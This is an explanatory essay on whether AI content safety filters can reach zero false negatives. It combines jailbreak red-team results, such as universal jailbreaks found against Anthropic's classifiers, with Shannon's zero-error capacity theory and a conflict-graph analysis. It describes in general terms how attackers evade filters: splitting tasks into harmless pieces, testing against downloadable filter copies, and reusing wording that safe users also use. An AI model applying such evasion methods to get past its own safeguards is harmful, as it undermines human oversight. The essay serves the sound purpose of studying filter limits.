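# Can a content safety filter have zero false negatives against adversaries?

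## What zero false negatives means for a safety filter

A content safety filter reads text going into or out of an AI model and either passes it or blocks it. AI companies use filters to keep their models from helping with things like making chemical weapons. They also train the models to refuse, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. A false negative is harmful text that the filter passes, and a false positive is harmless text that it blocks. Whether a filter can have zero false negatives against people who are trying to get past it depends on what "zero" means and on how much harmless text the filter may block.

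### Where a filter sits

An input filter reads the user's prompt before the model does, and an output filter reads the model's answer before the user does. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write what reaches the user as Filter(LLM(Filter(x))), where x is the prompt and LLM is the large language model. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a judge finds the answer harmful. So a false negative by the input filter doesn't always mean the attack succeeds, because the model may refuse or the output filter may catch the answer.

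*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course, describes the usual industrial setup, in which each filter is itself a smaller AI model. Output filters often run while the main model is still generating its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the AI company Anthropic. Its output filter re-estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) how harmful the full answer will be, and stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. During testing, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

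A third placement is on the whole exchange, where the filter reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless to a reader who has not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor system, uses this kind of "exchange" filter.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Every filter applies a policy, a rule that divides texts into harmful and harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. The model provider's rules determine a set P of permissible texts, and the filter is a function f with f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, a permissible substitute such as "I am unable to answer". The rules may concern form (no word from a given list of slurs) or meaning (no instructions for illegal activities). A computer can check a rule about form exactly,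 but a text can satisfy such a rule and still carry a harmful meaning, so nearly all the hard questions about filters are about meaning.

Different parties write the policies for different filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list Anthropic writes of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models for which each application's developer writes the policy and supplies it along with the text to classify. Older classifiers are not given a policy and instead infer one from thousands of labeled examples.

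Governments also write policies. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 types of risk and requires that at least 90% of sampled model output contain none of them.

A false negative is always relative to a policy. If the people who wrote the policy forgot a certain poison, a filter that passes the recipe has applied the policy correctly, and the mistake is theirs. They also have to draw a line between vague and usable information, and the number of false negatives depends on where they draw it. Sharma and colleagues asked testers to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Nine of the testers' reports succeeded on more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to count as harmful. When it had to match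 the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

### The filter that blocks everything

Xin and colleagues tested filters on 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. This table shows invented counts for a test of that size.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 397 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 417 |
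| Harmless prompts | 33 (false positives) | 384 (true negatives) | 417 |

The filter misses 20 of 417 harmful prompts, a false-negative rate of 4.8%, and blocks 33 of 417 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 7.9%. A filter that blocks every text would have zero false negatives against any adversary, but it would also block all 417 harmless prompts, and nobody could use the model behind it.

This trivial filter is a counterexample to the unqualified claim that no filter can have zero false negatives, so any sound argument for impossibility needs a premise about the harmless texts that the filter must let through. Gluch and colleagues, who present a cryptographic proof against a class of input filters, state in a footnote that the filter may not also reject the prompts of honest users. The Chinese standard similarly requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously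 solicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

Most real filters score text and block whatever scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, moving the filter gradually toward the useless extreme of blocking everything. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their testers refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version, with better training and a narrower policy, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. To set its threshold, they first capped the false positives (on one collection of multi-turn chats, at no more than half a percentage point above the unguarded model) and then caught as many jailbreaks as the cap allowed. Somebody who insists on zero false negatives has to do the reverse, fixing the false negatives at zero and then finding out how much harmless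 use the filter still allows.

### Three meanings of zero

People use "zero failures" for three different claims. The first is that no failures occurred in a test. The second is that the failure rate is zero on a fixed distribution of inputs, where each text has a set probability of appearing. The third and strongest is that no failing input exists, so the filter would not pass any harmful text that anyone could send. A demand for a model that cannot be jailbroken, like the US demand of 2026, requires the third claim to be true.

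A clean test does not establish a zero rate. Suppose a filter passes a fraction p of the harmful texts in some distribution. The chance that n independent draws from it show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that a clean test leaves standing at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 0 failures in 3,000 tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in their patients. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests. Kaur calculates that if a system has a 0.1% failure rate, a tester needs about 2,995 clean results to keep the risk of wrongly clearing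 it below 5%. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts.

At a rate of 0.1%, a filter lets through 1,000 of every million harmful requests. A filter that misses one in 10,000 harmful texts would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. Three million tests without a miss would lower the bound to one in a million, but no finite number of tests would lower it to zero.

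Even the 0.1% bound assumes that the test prompts are independent, and they often aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the actual number of prompts. A test of 3,000 prompts would then be equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 0.34%.

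The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Kaur shows this with a filter that fails on exactly the texts in some region A. If the test almost never draws from A and the users almost always do, the test will very likely be clean and the filter will fail nearly every time in use. Without an assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test puts no limit on failures after release. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The attack prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and we don't know how much the test sets differ from real attacks because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

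If a filter's false negative rate is exactly zero on some distribution, it misses no harmful text that the distribution can produce. It may still miss other texts, and a distribution fitted to last year's prompts may give zero probability to a code that somebody invents tomorrow. A tiny but nonzero rate leaves room for far more failures. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the texts on which the filter fails could be a negligible share of these strings and still be too many to list.

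### Why the adversary changes the question

An adversary is a sender who chooses the form of a harmful request so that the filter will pass it. Let fail(x) equal 1 if the text x is harmful and the filter passes it, and 0 otherwise. The average of fail(x) is the relevant measure when senders draw their texts from a distribution, and it can be very small. Against an adversary, the relevant measure is the maximum of fail(x) over all texts, which is 1 if the filter fails on even one text and 0 otherwise.

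Anthropic's own tests show that a clean record is weak evidence about that maximum. Over two months, 183 active participants worked on the prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, one method that works across the harmful requests in a domain. (They did extract some harmful answers, so the prototype did have false negatives.) In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a model behind filters for chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar reversal for a later version. Participants in the bounty program found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question, but expert testers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks,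 with substantial effort and automated tools.

A defender arguably doesn't need a filter with no failing inputs, since a failing text that nobody finds does no damage. Developers therefore also report how many hours an attack took to find. A high number doesn't show that the filter has no false negatives, and how reassuring it is depends on who the attacker is.

Adversaries differ first in how many attempts they get. If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing the filter, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1%, that probability is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. Anthropic says that in real use it could investigate accounts that keep triggering the filter and update the filter, whereas it left the filters unchanged in the demonstration. Many attempts also let an adversary split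 up a task. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who request harmless pieces separately and assemble them into something harmful, which can happen without any single text being a false negative.

An adaptive adversary uses the filter's earlier responses to choose the next text. A non-adaptive adversary might send a list written in advance. Sharma and colleagues told testers which of their answers had crossed the half-detail mark, then allowed them one retry. In the demonstration, an automatic grader gave feedback that Anthropic considers tighter than a real attacker would get, since a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Because adaptive attempts are not independent, Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred linked probes as a single trial. By that count, 3,000 probes by one persistent tester do not establish the 0.1% bound.

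Adversaries also differ in how much they know about the filter. An adversary may know nothing about it, know its general design (Sharma and colleagues described theirs to the testers), or have a complete copy. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, so an attacker facing a filter built on one of them can test attacks on a private copy as often as needed, even if the developer's policy stays secret. The filter's operator may then see only the final attempt.

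The number of attempts an adversary gets, the feedback they receive and their access to a copy of the filter all matter for any claim weaker than zero false negatives. But if a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text and no harmful text gets past it, none of these help the adversary. If some harmful text does get past it, an adversary who knows that text needs only one attempt.

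## Zero-error communication and the confusability graph

In 1948, Claude Shannon worked out how fast a sender can transmit over a noisy channel if the chance of a mistake only has to shrink toward zero as messages get longer. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), he asked how fast the sender can transmit if that chance must be exactly zero. The answer depends on which messages the receiver could mistake for each other. A filter that has to tell safe texts from unsafe ones faces a similar problem.

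### Rare errors and impossible errors

A channel takes an input symbol x and delivers an output symbol y with probability W(y|x). The sender and receiver agree in advance on a code, a list of words that each stand for one message. If the code has M words of n symbols each, its rate is log₂(M)/n bits per channel use.

Suppose a channel flips each bit with probability 1/1,000. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, about three bits in a million come out wrong. Repetition is slow, but much better codes exist. *Lower Bounds on the Probability of Error for Classical and Classical-Quantum Channels* (Dalai, 2012) gives the error probability of the best codes of length n as roughly e^(−nE(R)), where E(R) is positive for every rate R below the channel's capacity. This channel's capacity is about 0.989 bits per use, so the sender can make errors as rare as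 they like and still send almost 0.989 bits per use.

The zero-error capacity of the same channel is zero, because noise could flip any combination of bits and so turn any word into any other word of the same length. The chance that it flips every bit of a 1,000-bit word is 10^−3000, which is negligible in practice but not zero.

### The confusability graph

Two inputs x and x′ are confusable if some output y can come from either, meaning that W(y|x) and W(y|x′) are both positive. Shannon drew a point for each input and a line between every two confusable inputs, which gives the channel's confusability graph G.

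The graph depends only on which outputs are possible for each input. Lowering an output's probability from 0.4 to 0.0001 leaves the graph unchanged, but lowering it to zero may remove a line. Dalai notes that the zero-error capacity depends only on this graph, so two channels with the same graph have the same zero-error capacity even if one is far noisier.

An independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. If the sender uses only symbols from an independent set, each output could have come from just one of them, so the receiver always knows which was sent. Two confusable symbols share at least one possible output, and any rule for decoding that output is wrong for one of the two. So the largest number of messages that one use of the channel can carry without error is the size of the largest independent set, called the independence number, α(G).

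With n uses, the sender transmits words of n symbols. Two words are confusable if, at every position, their symbols are either equal or confusable. A single position with non-confusable symbols is enough to tell the words apart. The graph of all words with this rule is the strong product of n copies of G, written G^⊠n, and its independence number is the size of the largest error-free code of length n. To compare codes of different lengths, Shannon took the n-th root, which gives the equivalent number of safe symbols per use:

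Θ(G) = lim α(G^⊠n)^(1/n) as n → ∞

The zero-error capacity in bits is C₀ = log₂ Θ(G). The limit is also the least upper bound of the sequence, because a sender can repeat an error-free code to make a longer one. Any error-free code with M words of length n therefore gives the lower bound Θ(G) ≥ M^(1/n).

### When the capacity is zero

The zero-error capacity is zero exactly when every pair of symbols is confusable, meaning the graph has a line between every two points. In that case, any two words are confusable at every position, so no code of any length can have more than one word, and Θ(G) = 1. If even one pair is not confusable, the sender can use just those two symbols to transmit one bit per use without error, so the capacity is at least one bit per use.

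Two symbols are confusable if they can produce even one output in common. Suppose a channel delivers each bit correctly 99% of the time and delivers a blank otherwise. Its ordinary capacity is 0.99 bits per use, but its zero-error capacity is zero because 0 and 1 can both arrive as a blank.

### The five-symbol cycle

The classic example has five symbols, 0 to 4, arranged in a circle. Each symbol arrives either unchanged or as the next one around, so 0 arrives as 0 or 1, and 4 arrives as 4 or 0. Each symbol is then confusable with its two neighbors, and the graph is a pentagon.

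In one use of the channel, the sender can safely use two symbols, such as 0 and 2. Any three of the five symbols include two neighbors, which the receiver could confuse, so α(G) = 2. Using the same two symbols over two uses gives four safe pairs, but Shannon found a code with five. This table shows one such code and everything the receiver might see.

| Pair sent | Pairs that can arrive |
|---|---|
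| (0,0) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| (1,2) | (1,2), (1,3), (2,2), (2,3) |
| (2,4) | (2,4), (2,0), (3,4), (3,0) |
| (3,1) | (3,1), (3,2), (4,1), (4,2) |
| (4,3) | (4,3), (4,4), (0,3), (0,4) |

No pair appears twice in the right-hand column. The code works because the second symbol is twice the first, counting around the circle. If the first symbols of two pairs are neighbors, their second symbols are two steps apart and so not confusable. If the first symbols are not neighbors, the receiver can tell the pairs apart from those symbols alone. Five safe pairs in two uses amount to √5 ≈ 2.236 symbols per use, compared with 2 for the one-use code.

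A code can't have six safe pairs. Consider all the pairs in a code whose first symbol is 0 or 1. The receiver can confuse those first symbols, so it must distinguish the pairs by their second symbols. No more than two symbols can be safely distinguished from each other, so the code has at most two such pairs. The same holds for first symbols 1 or 2, and so on around the circle. Adding up the five cases counts every pair twice and gives at most 10, so the code has at most five pairs. The same argument for longer words shows that each extra use of the channel multiplies the size of the best code by at most 5/2. *Adversarial Network Coding* (2017) recounts that Shannon could only place the capacity of the pentagon between √5 and 5/2.

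The upper figure is the pentagon's exact zero-error capacity when the sender sees each output as it arrives, a case Shannon also studied. The sender and receiver can then divide the remaining messages evenly among the five symbols before each use. Each output could have come from only two symbols, so it eliminates three-fifths of those messages. Once only a few are left, the sender uses two non-confusable symbols to distinguish them. This feedback raises the pentagon's zero-error capacity from √5 to 5/2 symbols per use, although it does not raise a channel's ordinary capacity.

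### How Lovász proved that √5 is exact

In *On the Shannon Capacity of a Graph* (1979), László Lovász proved that no code of any length does better than √5. He assigned each symbol a vector of length 1 so that non-confusable symbols have perpendicular vectors. He also chose one more vector of length 1, the "handle" c.

The vectors of an independent set are perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared projections of c onto them add up to at most 1. If every squared projection is at least 1/θ, the set has at most θ members, so α(G) ≤ θ.

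To extend the bound to words, Lovász combined the vectors of a word's symbols into one longer vector, their tensor product. The inner product of two combined vectors is the product of the inner products at each position. If two words have non-confusable symbols at any position, one factor is zero, so their combined vectors are perpendicular too. The squared projection of the combined handle onto each word's vector is at least 1/θⁿ, so a code of length n has at most θⁿ words. The n-th root of the code's size is therefore at most θ for every n, so Θ(G) ≤ θ.

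For the pentagon, Lovász pictured an umbrella with five ribs, with the ribs and the handle all of length 1. He opened it until ribs two places apart were perpendicular. Those ribs point 144° apart around the handle, so if each rib makes an angle a with the handle, the condition is

cos²a + sin²a · cos 144° = 0

The solution is cos²a = 1/√5, so each squared projection is 1/√5 and θ = √5, which matches Shannon's code. Lean's *Shannon capacity of the pentagon* lists several machine-checked proofs of this result, written by AI systems in June and July 2026.

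The bound also shows that longer codes are not always better. With three uses, it allows at most 5^(3/2) ≈ 11.2 words, so a code can have at most 11. That is equivalent to about 2.22 symbols per use, which is less than the two-use code achieves.

### An adversary in place of noise

In Shannon's problem, the channel produces one of the possible outputs at random. In the adversarial version, an adversary chooses the output, and an omniscient adversary sees the whole transmitted word before choosing how to corrupt it. Zhang (2021), in *Zero-Error Communication over Adversarial MACs*, studies a case in which the output is a fixed function of the sender's transmission and the adversary's action, and nobody makes random choices.

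For each message, then, either the receiver decodes it correctly whatever the adversary does, or some corruption makes the receiver fail. An adversary who can see the message will use such a corruption whenever one exists, so the probability of failure is either 0 or 1. If the failure probability for the worst message is below 1, it must therefore be 0, so allowing a 99% chance of failure on that message is the same requirement as allowing none.

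Rudolf Ahlswede used this fact in 1970 to connect the two problems. He let the adversary choose any output that the noise could have produced, as *Computability of the Zero-Error Capacity of Noisy Channels* (Boche and Deppe, 2025) recounts. A code resists this adversary exactly when it is error-free on the noisy channel, so both problems have the same capacity.

Accepting a small failure rate, averaged over all messages, gains a designer almost nothing over requiring zero error. Suppose the adversary can defeat 1% of the words in a code. If the designer deletes those words, the adversary can't defeat any of the rest. Deleting 1% of the words loses only log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.015 bits in total. Even deleting half of them loses only one bit, or a thousandth of a bit per use over 1,000 uses, and the loss per use approaches zero as the words get longer. This is why Zhang, Jaggi and Budkuley (2020)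 can state in *Tight List-Sizes for Oblivious AVCs under Constraints* that against an omniscient adversary every error criterion is equivalent to zero error, without loss of rate. Zero-error theory also suits this problem because an adversary who sees the message can turn a very unlikely failure into a certain one.

The result depends on what the adversary sees. An oblivious adversary has to choose the corruption before the sender transmits. Because a corruption that defeats one message may do nothing to another, a low average failure rate can be easier to achieve than zero error. An oblivious adversary can still be powerful. Zhang and colleagues describe one who may flip any bits. This adversary picks a random code word and flips the transmitted bits wherever that word has a 1. The receiver gets the sum of two code words and can't tell which one the sender transmitted.

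Zhang points out that an adversarial channel reduces to Shannon's problem when the adversary may corrupt every position, but not when the number of positions it may corrupt is limited. For example, if the adversary can flip at most 10% of the bits, then 0 and 1 are confusable at any single position, but ten 0s and ten 1s are not confusable as words. With such a limit, one has to compare whole words because a graph of single symbols is not enough.

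If noise flips 10% of bits at random, the ordinary capacity is about 0.53 bits per use. If an omniscient adversary may choose which 10% to flip, standard bounds put the capacity between about 0.28 and 0.47. Zhang and colleagues describe the exact capacity of this type of channel as perhaps the most central open question in coding theory.

### How hard the capacity is to find

Lovász's bound settles the capacity of the five-symbol cycle. For the seven-symbol cycle and every longer odd cycle, the capacity was still unknown in August 2026, as Tandon (2026) reports in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity*. No solution appears to have been found by December. For seven symbols, Lovász's method gives an upper bound of about 3.3177. The table shows the best codes found so far at several lengths.

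| Uses | Words in the code | Equivalent symbols per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (the maximum) | 3 |
| 2 | 10 (the maximum) | 3.1623 |
| 3 | 33 (the maximum) | 3.2075 |
| 4 | 108 | 3.2237 |
| 5 | 367 | 3.2579 |
| 10 | 134,753 | 3.2580 |
| 500 | more than 10^256 | 3.2588 |

The 367-word code dates from 2019, and AI helped find the two longer codes in the summer of 2026. Itty, Rosin and colleagues used ChatGPT to find the code of length 10 (*Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles*, 2026). Using the 367-word code twice gives 367² = 134,689 words, and their rearrangement of it has 64 more. Other mathematicians turned the idea into a method for building ever longer codes, and Tandon refined that method to reach length 500. The 2026 work closed less than 2% of the gap between the 2019 code and Lovász's bound.

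Searching short codes doesn't reliably show what long ones can do. *The Shannon capacity of graph powers* (2025) describes a theorem by Noga Alon and Eyal Lubetzky that, for any fixed k, the independence numbers of a graph's first k products with itself aren't always enough to approximate its capacity closely. Shannon also conjectured that when a sender can choose between two separate channels at each use, the equivalent number of symbols is the sum of the numbers for the two channels. Alon disproved this by showing that it can be much larger.

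Boche and Deppe proved that no algorithm can compute the zero-error capacity of every channel from its probabilities. Their argument uses the bit-flipping channel, whose zero-error capacity is one bit when the flip probability δ is zero, but drops to zero when 0 < δ < 1/2. To compute the capacity, an algorithm would have to decide whether δ is exactly zero, given only a method for approximating δ as closely as desired.

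No algorithm can always tell whether a number is exactly zero, even if it can approximate the number to any precision. For any computer program, we can define δ as 2^−k if the program stops after k steps, and zero if it never stops. Running the program for m steps approximates δ to within 2^−m. But deciding whether δ is exactly zero means deciding whether the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

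Approximations can eventually confirm that two inputs are confusable, because both probabilities of some shared output will be clearly above zero once the estimates are close enough. But they can never rule confusability out, since a probability that looks like zero might be positive but smaller than the current margin of error. An algorithm can therefore recognize every channel with zero capacity if it runs long enough, but no algorithm can do the same for channels with positive capacity.

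This affects engineering problems such as tracking an unstable machine over a noisy channel, which Boche, Böck and colleagues (2022) study in *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making*. The tracking station can keep its error bounded with certainty if the channel's zero-error capacity exceeds the rate at which the machine's instability creates new uncertainty, and it can't if the capacity is lower. No digital computer can decide in general whether a given channel meets this condition. An idealized analog machine that stores real numbers exactly could, because it could test whether a probability is zero.

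The difficulty in Boche and Deppe's proof disappears if the probabilities are exact fractions or if the graph is given directly. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can compute the capacity from the graph. Searching longer and longer codes gives lower bounds that approach the capacity, but there is no known general method for computing upper bounds that do the same. A limit in the capacity's formula doesn't make it uncomputable, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. π is also a limit, and computers calculate it to trillions of digits.

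Checking a particular code is much easier than finding the capacity. To verify the 367-word code, a computer checks that each of its 67,161 pairs of words has at least one position where the two symbols are not confusable.

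## When safe and unsafe inputs can be perfectly separated

A filter only has to determine whether a message is safe, which is easier than identifying exactly which message was sent, as Shannon's receiver must. Two safe messages can look identical to the filter without causing an error, because errors come only from confusing a safe message with an unsafe one. A graph with lines only between safe and unsafe messages that can be confused with each other shows when a filter can be perfect. When it can't, the graph shows how much harmless use the filter must block to have zero false negatives.

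No published work appears to apply Shannon's graph to content filters. The argument here follows directly from the definitions, and parts of it closely resemble research on classifiers and on dishonest senders.

### Messages and the texts that can carry them

Here, a message is what a sender wants from the model, and a text is the string they submit to get it. The policy labels each message safe or unsafe. Let T(m) be the set of all texts that would get the sender of message m what they want. Two messages are confusable if their sets share a text. For example, a parent who wants to avoid accidents and a person who wants to poison someone could both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

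The condition "and still get what they want" is needed because an unsafe sender could otherwise submit any text and be confusable with everybody. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, make the same point about loan and university applicants. If every applicant could pass for any other, sorting them would be hopeless. They therefore assume that each type of applicant can imitate only certain other types, since a person with large debts and no job can't easily pass for a wealthy one with a secure career.

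The model behind a filter limits which inputs count as unsafe. A request for a mustard recipe will get past the filter, but the answer is useless to someone who wants mustard gas. The unsafe sets can therefore grow while the filter stays the same. If a new version of the model understands a code that the old one didn't, every harmful request written in that code joins the set of inputs with the same meaning.

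The conflict graph has a point for each message and a line between a safe message and an unsafe one whenever they share a text. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) uses this graph, under the same name, to study classifiers of images and other data. Its points are labeled examples, and a line joins two examples from different classes if an attacker could alter them until they look the same. The attacker in that paper alters examples of both classes, whereas nobody tampers with the safe messages that reach a filter. A safe message can still have many texts because honest people word the same request in different ways.

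Neither graph depends on how often anyone uses a particular text. *Non-Stochastic Information Theory* (Rangi and Franceschetti, 2019) builds a theory of communication without probabilities. It describes a channel by the set of outputs each input could produce, much as T(m) describes a message by its possible texts.

Conflicts arise because the labels apply to messages. If a policy labels the texts themselves, as in the definition by Glukhov and colleagues, no text is both harmful and harmless. A perfect filter then exists in principle, because the policy itself is one. But conflicts can return if the filter doesn't see the whole text. A filter that reads only the first 1,000 words can't distinguish texts that differ only after that point. For such a filter, one has to compare the signals it receives instead of the full texts. This can add lines to the graph but never remove any.

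### The separation condition

A filter makes a false negative on an unsafe message if it passes any of the message's texts, since an adversary will choose a text that passes. Safe senders don't usually choose their words with the filter in mind, so they might submit any of a message's texts. The filter therefore makes a false positive on a safe message if it blocks any of them.

With these definitions, perfect separation is possible exactly when no safe message shares a text with an unsafe one, meaning that the conflict graph has no lines. The proof has two halves:

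- Suppose a safe message s and an unsafe message u share a text t. If the filter passes t, the sender of u can submit it and get through. If the filter blocks t, it blocks a text that the sender of s might submit. Either way, the filter makes an error.
- Suppose no safe message shares a text with an unsafe one. Let the filter block every text that belongs to an unsafe message and pass all others. No unsafe message gets through, and no safe message has a blocked text.

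When two messages do share a text, better training or more computing power can't help, because any filter has to give that text a single verdict. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't avoid the problem either, as shown below. When no messages share a text, the proof guarantees only that a perfect filter exists, and it may be impossible to run in a reasonable time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its argument doesn't require the two kinds of prompt to be identical.

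If an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ε, a classifier can have zero error under attack only if the classes are at least 2ε apart (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*). If they are closer, the attacker can move an input from each class to the same point between them.

### The price of zero false negatives

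When the graph has lines, a filter can still have zero false negatives by blocking every text that belongs to an unsafe message. Any filter with zero false negatives must block every safe message that shares a text with an unsafe one, but it doesn't have to block any other safe messages. If each safe message is weighted by its share of harmless use, the smallest share of harmless use that such a filter can block is the total weight of the safe messages with at least one line.

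This loss is easy to calculate from the graph by adding up the safe messages that have a line, whereas nobody has managed to calculate the Shannon capacity of a cycle of seven symbols. The graph itself is hard to determine because the unsafe sets include texts that nobody has thought of yet.

Independent sets also describe what every other filter can do. The safe messages that a filter never blocks and the unsafe messages that it never passes form an independent set, because if a safe and an unsafe message in the set shared a text, the filter would have to both pass and block it. Conversely, for any independent set in the conflict graph, a filter that blocks the texts of its unsafe messages and passes everything else handles every message in the set correctly. A filter with zero false negatives corresponds to an independent set that contains all the unsafe messages.

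### A worked example

Suppose a filter handles five safe messages, s1 to s5, with weights 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, for a total of 100 units of safe use. It also handles three unsafe messages, u1, u2 and u3, and passing any of them carries a penalty of 1 unit. u1 shares one text with s3 and another with s4, and u2 shares a text with s4. No other safe-unsafe pair shares a text.

A filter with zero false negatives has to block s3 and s4, which loses 25 units of safe use. The table compares it with filters that let some unsafe messages through. All of them block u3, which loses no safe use because u3 has no conflicts.

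| Unsafe messages passed | Safe messages blocked | Unsafe cost | Safe cost | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s3, s4 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| u1 | s4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| u2 | s3, s4 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| u1, u2 | None | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The filter with the least total error passes both u1 and u2, and its total error is 2. Every filter makes an error on u1 or s3 because they share a text, and on u2 or s4 for the same reason. The two pairs are separate and each error adds at least 1 to the total, so no filter can have a total error below 2.

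Which filter is best depends on how bad a false negative is. If each one counts as w units of error instead of 1, passing u1 and u2 is still best when w is below 10. When w is between 10 and 15, catching u2 and passing only u1 is best. Above 15, the filter with zero false negatives has the least total error. So somebody who considers one harmful answer as bad as losing 20 units of safe use would choose zero false negatives here, even without treating zero as an absolute rule.

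Now suppose someone discovers a way to get u3 answered by submitting a text that senders of s1 also use, which adds one line to the graph. A filter with zero false negatives must now block s1 as well, so its minimum false positives rise from 25 to 75. The least total error rises only from 2 to 3, because the filter can pass u3 too. Zero false negatives now gives the lowest weighted error only if w is above 50.

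The new line forces a filter with zero false negatives to block half of all safe use, even if only one person a century submits u3 in the words of s1. Discovering new attacks can add lines but can't remove them, so for a given model and set of safe messages, the share of safe use that such a filter is known to have to block can only rise or stay the same.

### Senders who want to be confused

In Shannon's problem, the sender wants the receiver to tell the messages apart, and noise makes that harder. With a filter, the attacker makes it harder on purpose by looking for texts that safe senders also use.

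Because of this difference, the heaviest independent set doesn't always give a filter with zero false negatives. Shannon's sender can use two of the pentagon's five symbols and never send the other three, but a filter's designer can't stop people from sending u1. In the worked example, the heaviest independent set consists of all five safe messages and u3, and weighs 101. The corresponding filter lets u1 and u2 through. Zero false negatives requires the set of s1, s2, s5 and all three unsafe messages, which weighs only 78.

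*Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2020) studies a sender between these extremes, who wants to mislead the receiver about some messages and tell the truth about others. The receiver announces in advance how it will interpret each report, and the sender then picks the report that suits them best. Vora and Kulkarni connect two messages in a graph if the sender is willing to pass one off as the other. They prove that the messages the receiver can be sure of recovering form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are connected, and that the receiver can recover a largest such set.

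In their model, the sender can transmit any report, so only the sender's preferences limit lying. Those preferences don't help a filter against attackers, who would all rather pass than be blocked, so the filter has to rely on what each sender is able to submit.

### Safe senders who rephrase

A filter with zero false negatives must block every text that an unsafe sender could use, including texts that safe senders also use. If safe senders give up when they are blocked, those safe messages are lost. If they are willing to reword, fewer may be lost, because a safe sender can switch to a text that no unsafe sender can use. If every safe message has such a text, and safe senders keep rewording for as long as it takes to find it, the filter can have zero false negatives without losing any safe messages.

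Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer give an example with three types of applicant: low, middle and high. Each type can pass for the next one up but no further, and the institution wants to accept only the middle and high types. If it accepts people who present themselves as middle, low applicants can also get in. If it accepts only people who present themselves as high, it gets exactly the applicants it wants, because middle applicants can pass for high but low applicants can't. This policy rejects any middle applicant who truthfully presents as middle.

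In the worked example with its original three conflicts, suppose s4 has a second wording that is useless to u1 and u2. If all the senders of s4 find this wording, the price of zero falls from 25 to 15. How many will find it is uncertain, since some people will leave after one refusal. The filter can show senders exactly which wording it would accept, because attackers can't use that wording.

Rephrasing makes it harder to find the best compromise when a filter may have some false negatives. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer give a fast algorithm that finds the best rule among those under which nobody gains by misreporting. They show that the problem is NP-hard without that restriction, even when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection. This means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A designer who requires zero false negatives avoids this difficulty, because the best filter then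 blocks the texts of unsafe messages and nothing else.

### Randomized filters

A randomized filter passes each text t with some probability p(t). If t belongs to an unsafe message, zero false negatives requires p(t) to be exactly 0. The filter must therefore block t every time, just as a deterministic filter would, even when t also belongs to a safe message.

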